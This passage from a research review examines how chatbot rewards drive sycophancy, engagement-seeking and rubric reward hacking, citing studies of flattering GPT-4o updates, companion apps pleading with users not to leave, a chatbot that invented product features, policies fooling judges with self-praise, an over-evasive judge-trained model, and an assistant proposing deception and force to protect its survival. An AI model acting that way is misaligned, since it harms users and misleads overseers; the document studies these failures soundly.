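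The episode reveals less about the model's motives. Whatever restrained the earlier model did not last when its rewards changed. That restraint could have been a habit, a wish to satisfy a stricter grader or some care for users, because retraining can weaken any of these. OpenAI also does not describe testing whether the updated model behaved differently when it believed nobody would rate it.

The company proposed, among other remedies, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, though this could also reward a model for teaching users to expect praise. Training a chatbot to keep people using it creates a similar incentive.

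### Sycophancy scores since GPT-5

For its next major model, GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and made the scores part of the reward in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On prompts that might draw out flattery, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early trials on live traffic, sycophantic replies from the main model were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

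So developers can substantially reduce sycophancy when they measure and penalise it. The live results are more convincing than the test scores, because GPT-5 had been trained on scores much like those used in the test. Neither result shows that GPT-5 cared more about users than GPT-4o did, because a model that had only learned to avoid what the sycophancy grader penalised would also have improved on both.

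By August 2025, ChatGPT's default model had become much less sycophantic, but it still often handled vulnerable users poorly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published that October, reports its results on newer tests. In difficult conversations, its replies met OpenAI's standards 50.7 per cent of the time for emotional reliance and 27.3 per cent for mental health. After OpenAI worked on these problems directly, with input from more than 170 mental health experts, the figures rose to 97.6 and 92.6 per cent.

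The GPT-5 figures appear to be the latest sycophancy rates OpenAI has published. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers simulated mental health conversations and deception of users, but sycophancy does not appear in any of its headings on safety, health or alignment. OpenAI may now treat flattery as part of those broader subjects, which makes progress since GPT-5 hard to judge.

Language models across the industry may be getting more likely to agree with users. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026; roughly, "AI models no longer invent references, but they flatter more and more") describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models change over time. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three grew stronger, including the tendency to agree with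 users. OpenAI's improvement was in its own models and on its own measure, so it doesn't rule out a general trend in the other direction.

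## Where did engagement rewards lead recommenders and companion chatbots?

Many companies reward software for engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, viewing time and return visits, rather than for users' stated opinions, such as a thumbs-up. Recommenders, the programs that select which posts or videos a person sees, have learned from engagement for longer than chatbots have. At least one maker of companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, later adopted the same measures.

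### How reactions become a ranking

A social media feed typically ranks posts in two steps. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely a particular user is to react to each post in each of several ways. The system then adds up these probabilities, using weights that the company has chosen:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Recommenders put the posts with the highest scores at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used ten predictions of user behavior, including the chance that a user would reply, watch an embedded video or linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. Companies also test different rankings on live users to find the one that brings the most people back.

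The ranking program works much like best-of-N selection, except that the candidates come from other users instead of a language model. Those users can learn what gets promoted and write more of it.

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to promote posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", citing users' wellbeing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pointed to research suggesting that contact with friends and family is good for people and that passive scrolling may not be. He said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. No program could measure whether an interaction was meaningful, so Facebook counted reactions, comments and shares. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the scoring in the Wall Street Journal in 2021, using internal documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment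 earned thirty, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other.

A like earns one point and a substantial comment earns thirty, whether the comment congratulates someone or insults them. Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of writing a substantial comment on it. For an angry post about politics, the chances are 5 and 4 per cent. Ignoring the adjustments, the photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the angry post scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25. The angry post ranks higher, although the user is only a quarter as likely to like it.

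Facebook's data scientists found that the change had harmed public content such as politics and news, and that misinformation and abuse were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had begun attacking their opponents more because such posts now spread further. One Polish party's staff estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Hagey and Horwitz also reported that Facebook had been worried about a fall in commenting and posting, so wellbeing was not its only reason for the change.

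### What Twitter's users said they wanted

People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed might simply reflect their choices. To test this, Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged these tweets in random order.

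The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in a plain list, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility towards the other political side and left readers feeling worse about it. When users were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, they rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So a ranking can increase use while showing people political posts they want to see less than those in a plain list, even if it does no worse on other subjects.

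Milli and colleagues also tried re-sorting each user's tweets by the user's answers about what they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's opponents and less criticism of the user's side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore replaced a bias towards engaging tweets with a bias towards the user's side, which resembles sycophancy.

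The users were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study captured only a moment in each feed. It is also harder to establish how a ranking affects people than what it promotes. Experiments lasting up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents.

### Choosing replies that keep people talking

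*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai, an app on which people chat with invented characters, applied engagement rewards to language models early on. The company started with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversations had made it dull. It then trained a small reward model to predict from a reply whether the user would keep talking. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement.

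The researchers took the labels from users' behaviour, so nobody had to rate replies. In one version, they marked the last reply or the last few in each conversation as unengaging and all the earlier ones as engaging. In another, they marked a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one. In a third, they marked a reply as good only if the user kept talking and didn't ask for a replacement. The company tested each version on new users for thirty days. The table gives the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

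| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back. Another reward favored replies that users didn't ask the chatbot to replace, which is closer to rewarding approval. It kept twice as many extra users but barely lengthened their conversations. Longer conversations therefore aren't necessarily better, even for a company that cares only about use.

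Star ratings worked less well. Users gave the top rating to 84 per cent of the messages they rated, and a reward model that predicted top ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. This helps explain why a company might prefer behavioural data to ratings, since nearly every user's behaviour can be measured and few users give low ratings.

The method labels the last reply in every conversation a failure, even if it was a kind goodnight. If the woman with the antidepressant told such a chatbot that she was stopping her tablets, a reply that persuaded her to ring her doctor straight away might end the conversation and so count as a failure, while one that drew her into a long talk about being free of pills would count as a success. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people keep talking because they find a chatbot captivating, and did not measure wellbeing.

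### One more thing before you go

People also keep talking for reasons other than enjoyment, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found in their study of goodbyes, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. GPT-4o played a user who chatted briefly with a companion app and then said it was leaving, 200 times for each of six apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for example by suggesting that it was too soon to go or that the chatbot would suffer. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, made no such attempts.

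The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people who had talked to a chatbot for fifteen minutes. Each person sent a goodbye, received one of six replies and could then stop or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that used the same tactics and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Inclination to quit the app (0–100) |
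|---|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic increased use, but enjoyment didn't explain the increase. The promise of one more thing kept people talking by making them curious, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. With the other tactics, people sent some of the extra messages out of anger. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many said so politely, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

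Engagement is therefore a different reward from approval. Someone who writes "Are you threatening me?" disapproves of the chatbot but has still sent another message, and a reward model like Chai's would score the chatbot higher for that. Rewarding long-term use instead would discourage some of this behaviour, because people said that pleading and grabbing would make them want to quit. But the promise of one more thing, which kept people in the conversation longest, made them no more likely to want to quit than a plain farewell, so a company could use it without seeing any loss in its figures.

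It is less clear where the clinging replies came from. Fiction is full of lovers who beg each other to stay, so a language model playing a devoted character could produce such lines without being rewarded for them. An engagement reward could then make them more common. The companies might also have written instructions that encouraged them, and users create the characters on several of the apps. Chai had published a method for lengthening conversations but had the lowest rate of clinging replies among the five apps, although its system may have changed since 2023. The differences between the apps therefore can't be attributed to engagement rewards alone.

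### Comfort, attachment and loneliness

Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas also worked on, found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week of daily use, people felt less lonely after each conversation. They also underestimated how much the chatbot would help. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a study of Japanese adults in which those who used AI companions tended to report higher wellbeing, especially if they were very lonely.

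The relief may not build up over time. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI friend or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The AI improved their mood more than the journal did, but only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end. Their loneliness fell by about 9 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The AI expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to offer empathy in return to a person. The researchers suggest that caring for someone may matter as much as receiving care, and a chatbot gives people little chance to do that. They add that AI companions might still help people who have fewer chances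 to meet others, such as isolated older people.

In the largest trial of ordinary chatbot use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as the time of year, could have caused either change.

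People spent the most time with the expressive voice, about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text. After adjusting for time spent, those with the expressive voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those with text, which is evidence against the idea that whatever holds attention also harms people. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than conversations on topics of the person's choice.

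The heaviest users in all the groups tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable by the end, even after accounting for how they started. But participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that talking longer caused the difference. Someone having a bad month might feel lonelier and turn to the chatbot more.

Longer studies have the same difficulty. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved with chatbots spent less time with people, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The links were small, and the second survey measured chatbot involvement, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so loneliness could have driven the chatbot use. Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults over a year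 in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Increased use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness, as measured by a single question about feeling isolated. It did not predict lower scores on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected on that measure later used chatbots more.

Dependence isn't unique to companion chatbots. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend 21 days either talking to a companion or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

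The evidence of harm is stronger for some people than for users overall. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions. The Japanese study found the opposite pattern among very lonely people. Both findings could be correct for the people studied, because neither study assigned people to use a companion and having few contacts is not the same as feeling lonely.

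### Is the reward to blame, or the business?

Companion apps earn more from advertising, subscriptions and extras when people use the apps more. This gives companies a reason to choose engagement as the reward. They also have a reason to write clingy characters and send notifications, which would affect users even if no model learned from a reward.

We can isolate a reward's effects by looking at a company that changes it while staying in the same business. Facebook's ranking system at first gave the angry emoji five times as many points as a like. In 2021, Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post that the company had cut the emoji's weight to zero the year before. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less violent content, and used Facebook as much as before. Chai's three reward models also had different effects within one app. So a company's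 need for revenue doesn't force it to use a particular reward, and some harmful rewards don't make it money.

Another way is to study the behaviour apart from the business. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-70B, a model anyone can download. They found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, including joking, claiming to have feelings and taking a personal interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this direction, they made five versions that ranged from cold to very warm. More than 2,000 British adults then each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

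In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, but those versions left them sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or loneliness. For 23 per cent of all participants, attachment rose while liking fell, and this was somewhat more common with the relationship-seeking versions.

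No company was trying to keep these users, and no engagement reward had shaped the differences between the versions. The behaviour alone created attachment, without any measurable benefit. Its appeal was greatest at the start, so a reward based on single conversations, whether from engagement or thumbs-up clicks, would favour it more than people's later opinions justify. A non-profit that trained on either could get a similar result. However, the warmest version was less appealing than a moderately warm one.

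AI assistants may displace some human contact even when they are neither rewarded for engagement nor seeking it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the AI. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't measurably improve. Even an assistant that cared about its users could reduce their contact with other people just by being useful, unless it also encouraged them to ask a friend.

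The comparison with recommenders is weakest when we ask how reward affects care. A program that ranks tweets has learned to predict reactions and has no concern for people that an engagement reward could weaken. Its record shows which content such a reward favours. A language model may have learned some concern for people from human writing, and training on an engagement reward could weaken that concern or leave it intact.

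Chai's experiment doesn't settle this, even though it used a language model. Chai used the reward only to choose among replies, never to change the chatbot's parameters, so any care the chatbot had remained, however rarely users saw it. Irvine and colleagues planned to train the chatbot itself on the conversations it produced. In the nearest published test of that step, an initially cautious model became harmful when Williams and colleagues trained it, but they rewarded simulated ratings, not the length of conversations. None of the companion studies compares how the same model treats people before and after engagement training.

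## Do AI judges with written principles reward welfare or approval?

Developers can write down what makes an answer good and have another model apply that description, instead of relying on records of how people react, such as clicks and return visits. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed the best-known version of this method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted a harmless assistant without asking people which answers were harmful, so they wrote sixteen short principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model use them to judge answers.

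### From a principle to a reward

The method begins before any reward. A model trained only to be helpful answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies, such as one for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised its own answer in the light of a principle and rewrote it. Bai and colleagues trained a base model on the rewritten answers, which gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. The reward came from a further sequence of steps:

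1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A second model, the judge, reads the request, both answers and a principle picked at random. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The judge treats this as a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" are its verdict.
4. A reward model learns to predict these verdicts from the request and the answers, without seeing the principle.
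5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, as in RLHF.

If the judge gives answer A a probability of t, an accurate reward model will score the answers so that

r(A) − r(B) = ln(t / (1 − t))

This is the Bradley-Terry rule with the judge in place of the raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as this substitution. Training can therefore amplify a judge's slight preferences just as it amplifies people's.

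In Bai and colleagues' main experiments, the judge was a base model that had been shown a few examples of judging. It had learned what a wise and friendly person is like from human writing, not from ratings. In another version, the judge was an assistant trained on human ratings, which reasoned in writing before it chose. The probabilities it gave were nearly always close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the model trained on them learned to give extreme responses, so Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent.

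The judge assessed only harmlessness. For helpfulness, the researchers kept 135,296 human comparisons, which they mixed with 182,831 of the judge's. A sincere request for encouragement, like the one from the woman with the antidepressant, would probably have been treated as an ordinary request for help and gone to human raters. So the original constitution was hardly applied to the conversations in which flattery is most tempting.

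### One request, two principles

Suppose a judge does have to choose between "You've got this!" and the careful answer about withdrawal. If the principle is to choose the answer that better serves her long-term wellbeing, a competent judge should usually choose the careful one. If the principle is to choose the more helpful answer, the verdict depends on how the judge interprets "helpful". The judge could favor the cheerful answer because it gives her only the encouragement she asked for.

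The table uses invented verdicts to show how much this could matter. Cheerful answers make up 30 per cent of the model's replies before training, and β is 1.

| Principle | Judge prefers the careful answer | Reward lead of the careful answer | Cheerful answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term wellbeing | 85% | +1.73 | 7% |
| Helpfulness | 30% | −0.85 | 50% |
| Either one, at random | 57.5% on average | +0.30 | 24% |

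The judge and the answers are the same in every row. Limiting the verdicts to between 40 and 60 per cent would change the last row again. The 85 would become 60 and the 30 would become 40, so the average would be 50 and the careful answer would have no lead. A near-certain judgment that she was in danger would then count for no more than a mild preference for obliging her.

Both AI judges and people can favour evasions like "I can't give medical advice". Anthropic's crowdworkers had earlier rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. The model trained on the AI judge's verdicts was almost never evasive and explained its objections instead. New crowdworkers rated it more harmless than the models trained on human feedback alone. But Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion,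 and the earlier ones never received that instruction, so the comparison partly reflects better instructions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Both companies now publish much longer documents. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and write that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". They want Claude to care about the people it talks to and to weigh their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. Claude should not flatter people, or encourage engagement or reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection, which is a standard close to considered approval.

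OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them", and should behave like a conscientious employee who doesn't say yes to everything. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's "broader, long-term goals", the assistant should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. The careful answer about the antidepressant follows this guidance almost exactly.

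However, OpenAI gives these instructions different levels of authority. The rule against sycophancy holds unless a user or developer explicitly lifts it, while the advice to point out a conflict with long-term goals is a guideline that context alone can override. A judge would have to decide whether asking for encouragement is enough to override that guideline. OpenAI also promises people easy access to safety-critical information, which supports giving the warning. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August update that clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises, such as the idea that stopping must be safe because she feels well.

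OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", though someone still has to decide which time is beneficial. The article also explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that it wants its models to follow a ranked set of instructions rather than pursue that goal on their own. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions very broadly. An assistant could meet this standard by warning the woman because its instructions call for it. Anthropic hopes its assistant would have a different reason, but a judge that reads only the warning can't tell which reason produced it.

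Writing a principle down doesn't by itself make it part of the reward. As *SpecEval* (2025) points out, OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited excessive sycophancy when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o start flattering users. OpenAI reports that overall compliance with the Spec rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover everything in the Spec, from tone to dangerous requests, so they don't measure flattery separately.

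### How far can one principle go?

A judge might need only a short instruction rather than a long document that anticipates particular conflicts. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested the instruction to do what's best for humanity, expressed as nine similar questions. One asked which response someone "who deeply loves humanity" would prefer. A 175-billion-parameter base model used these questions to judge pairs of answers to 97,706 prompts about an AI's own ambitions and attitudes, such as wanting power or resisting shutdown.

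The reward model trained on these verdicts rejected statements of such ambitions nearly as well as one trained with principles written for each ambition. It also did better than a reward model trained on human judgments at recognising ordinary harmful replies, which its training had not covered. Only the largest reward models reliably recognised the ambitions, though smaller ones still learned to recognise ordinary harm.

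These results support the hope that reward training can draw on what a model learned from human writing. The judge used its pre-training to work out what a person who loves humanity would say about secrecy or force, without being told, and the assistant's answers changed accordingly. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, an assistant trained only to be helpful suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. After training with the general principle and human helpfulness ratings, the assistant replied that its role was to serve humanity, not to ensure its own survival.

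But the questions also rewarded models for saying they cared. One had the judge pick the response that "most clearly indicates" that the AI puts humanity's good above its own interests. A model can satisfy that by talking about humanity's good. Kundu and colleagues don't assume that their models had desires, and they leave open whether removing the outward signs of a bad trait makes a system safer, especially once models can tell stated objectives from hidden ones. They also didn't target sycophancy, and a judge that recognises a stated wish for power won't necessarily recognise an answer that goes along with a patient's mood and neglects her welfare.

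A principle based on love of humanity was not enough to make the assistant useful, either. When the researchers trained it on the judge's verdicts alone, it became evasive after about 250 steps and told people to consult trusted human experts, much like the reply that refuses to discuss the antidepressant. This version was the most harmless of the three they compared on an automatic harmfulness score, but crowdworkers found it less and less helpful. Adding people's ratings of helpfulness prevented the problem, so in this case human approval corrected a judge whose principle sounded more caring than anything the raters had been asked.

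Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge problem" that the AI itself decides what is good for humanity. Its interpretation of "good" depends on its pre-training data, and probably varies with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that developers may have trouble spotting the resulting bias before release. OpenAI makes a related argument for detailed rules. If the only instruction is to be helpful and safe, people have nothing specific to dispute.

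### Teaching the principles to the model

In Constitutional AI, only the judge reads the principle during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues introduced in December 2024, also teaches the rules to the model being trained. The model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety rules, reasoning about how they apply. A judge with the same rules discards poor answers. The developers then delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge scores the answer without seeing the reasoning, so the model isn't directly rewarded for reasoning that merely sounds dutiful.

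Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner's cheating experiment suggests why this might work, since their model picked up habits of thought from the reasoning in its training text. Reasoning about how a rule protects a patient could become more common in the same way. But a model can consult a rule either because it protects the patient or because the judge will enforce it. Knowing the rules helps a caring model, and it also gives an approval-seeking model an accurate idea of what its grader rewards, which Cotra's argument requires. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may produce the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave differently in new situations, and it says deliberative alignment is not a complete solution.

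### Marking by checklist

Developers increasingly give the judge a rubric, a checklist written for the particular request. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, whose principles were the same for every task. A rubric for the antidepressant request might give four points for mentioning withdrawal symptoms, three for suggesting a call to the prescriber, two for acknowledging why she wants to stop, and one for leaving the decision to her. The careful answer would score all ten points, while "You've got this!" would score perhaps three.

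This makes "helpful" much less vague, because whoever writes the rubric has already noticed that pleasing her and helping her differ. The judge only has to check each item. But a response that lists two pages of side effects and gives each remaining item one line also scores ten, and she might stop reading before she reached the advice to call someone.

Models learn to exploit such gaps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics. During training, the judge that supplied the reward and a stronger model graded their answers to different sets of questions. The comparison showed that the models were learning to satisfy the judge that supplied the reward without writing better answers.

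The proposed remedy deletes a random part of each rubric at every training step, and deleting 30 to 50 per cent worked best. This raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3 per cent on a set of hard medical questions and up to 7 per cent on research questions, and narrowed the gap between the judges. The gains are understandably modest. Over many steps, a badly worded item keeps roughly the same weight relative to the others, so exploiting it is rewarded less reliably but still rewarded. The stronger judge is still a model reading text, so its higher scores for medical answers are not evidence that patients did better.

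*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. It cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which policies met a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers fell.

### What judges overrate

An AI judge has no plan to defend and no pride to hurt. Unlike the woman, it loses nothing when an answer tells her she may be wrong, so one cause of sycophancy disappears. Other causes remain. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

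score = true quality + bias + noise

and lists sycophancy among the possible biases, along with verbosity and self-certification, in which an answer vouches for its own quality. A judge can overrate agreement without vanity if it has learned from people that agreeable answers are good ones. Most assistants that could serve as judges have themselves been through training on human preferences.

The noise matters less than the bias because it tends to cancel out over many answers. Suppose the careful answer has a true quality of 0.8, and the judge has no bias for or against it. A slightly worse answer, at 0.7, ends by declaring that it follows clinical best practice, which raises its score by 0.2. It then scores 0.9 and wins on average, however many times the judge repeats the comparison. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites a similar case, in which He and colleagues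 observed models writing long evaluations of their own answers that fooled the judges checking those answers against rubrics. He and colleagues responded by adding rubric items against the practice.

Judges may also favour writing like their own. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models tended to score their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. If the policy and the judge are versions of the same model, this bias could reward writing that sounds like an AI assistant, whether or not it helps the reader. Individual quirks partly offset one another in a large group of raters, but a single judge applies the same quirks to every comparison, and training can give the policy millions of chances to exploit them. Picking a principle at random for each verdict, as Bai and colleagues did, adds some variety, but the same model still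 interprets all the principles.

Their own results include an early example of what a policy can learn to do for reward. After too much training, it began adding stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to its replies to most hostile prompts. When someone asked whether white people were superior to other races, it said the idea was false and harmful, then told the person they were worthy exactly as they were. A reassurance given to nearly everyone can't depend on what a particular person needs. The policy may have had no view of the judge and simply picked up a phrase that scored well, but either way the reward favoured the language of care over attention to the person.

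Bai and colleagues found that rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. With an AI judge, developers can change a sentence and have every pair of answers judged again, whereas new instructions to human raters mean paying for new ratings. But rewriting works only for faults that somebody notices, and the judge that Williams and colleagues used as a filter let borderline cases through.

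### Compared with human feedback

The 2026 statistical review reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarising and dialogue, at much lower cost. For sycophancy, matching human feedback is a doubtful achievement, because if people reward "You've got this!", a judge that perfectly reproduces their verdicts will reward it too. A judge improves on human raters only where it disagrees with them and is right, but a measure of agreement with those raters counts such disagreements as errors.

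Bai and colleagues compared human and AI feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness but didn't measure flattery separately. A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same pairs of answers. Users would label the pairs for one copy, paid raters for another, and an AI judge with a principle about long-term wellbeing for the third. The pairs would have to be identical because Blank and colleagues found that a model can pick up sycophancy from the model that wrote the preferred answers. OpenAI reduced sycophancy in GPT-5 by scoring replies for it, which shows that scoring for a named fault can work but doesn't compare these three sources of labels.

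Even a judge that performed best in such a test would receive no data on whether the woman rang her doctor or relapsed. If it underestimates how often people ignore a gentle warning, its verdicts won't reveal the mistake, and the policy will learn to warn people too gently.

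## Can human feedback be collected so that it tracks welfare?

The woman with the antidepressant, unlike an AI judge, eventually finds out whether she relapses. Developers could ask her for feedback again later, ask someone who knows more about withdrawal, or ask about something other than whether she liked the answer.

### Rating advice after seeing where it led

When people rate advice before acting on it, they rate it partly on how well they expect things to go, and the advice itself can raise that expectation. Training on such ratings rewards a model for making people optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters the likely consequences first. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps:

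1. A chatbot advises a user, who then acts, for example by buying a television.
2. Another model, the world model, predicts what follows from that action. Developers can leave the conversation out of its prompt, so that nothing the chatbot said affects the prediction.
3. A rater who has seen both the conversation and the predicted outcome says which of two chatbots gave better service.
4. Ordinary preference training makes the better-rated kind of advice more likely.

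The researchers tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. No people took part in the training. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the chatbots, simulated the customer, the rater and the world. In the shopping task, the customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which of three televisions had it. Buying a product without the feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a product with the feature scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

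Training on immediate ratings taught a Llama-2-7B chatbot to invent product features. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the benefit customers got from their purchases averaged −0.71. When it was trained on ratings given with hindsight instead, its average rating was only 0.41, but the average benefit to customers rose to 0.18.

Two hundred people then shopped with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. They all rated the service before buyers found out whether the product had the feature they needed, and again afterward. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

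| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not show which chatbot was misleading people. But the customers learned the outcome within a five-minute study, and the researchers had told them what to want. The woman's outcome takes weeks, and she has to decide for herself what counts as a good one.

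Hindsight also reveals only the results of the choice a person made. In one test, a simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable model, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer bought the $950 one and had no reason to complain. Developers can fix this in a simulated shop by showing raters every option, but nobody can show the woman how she would have felt if she had stopped overnight instead of tapering.

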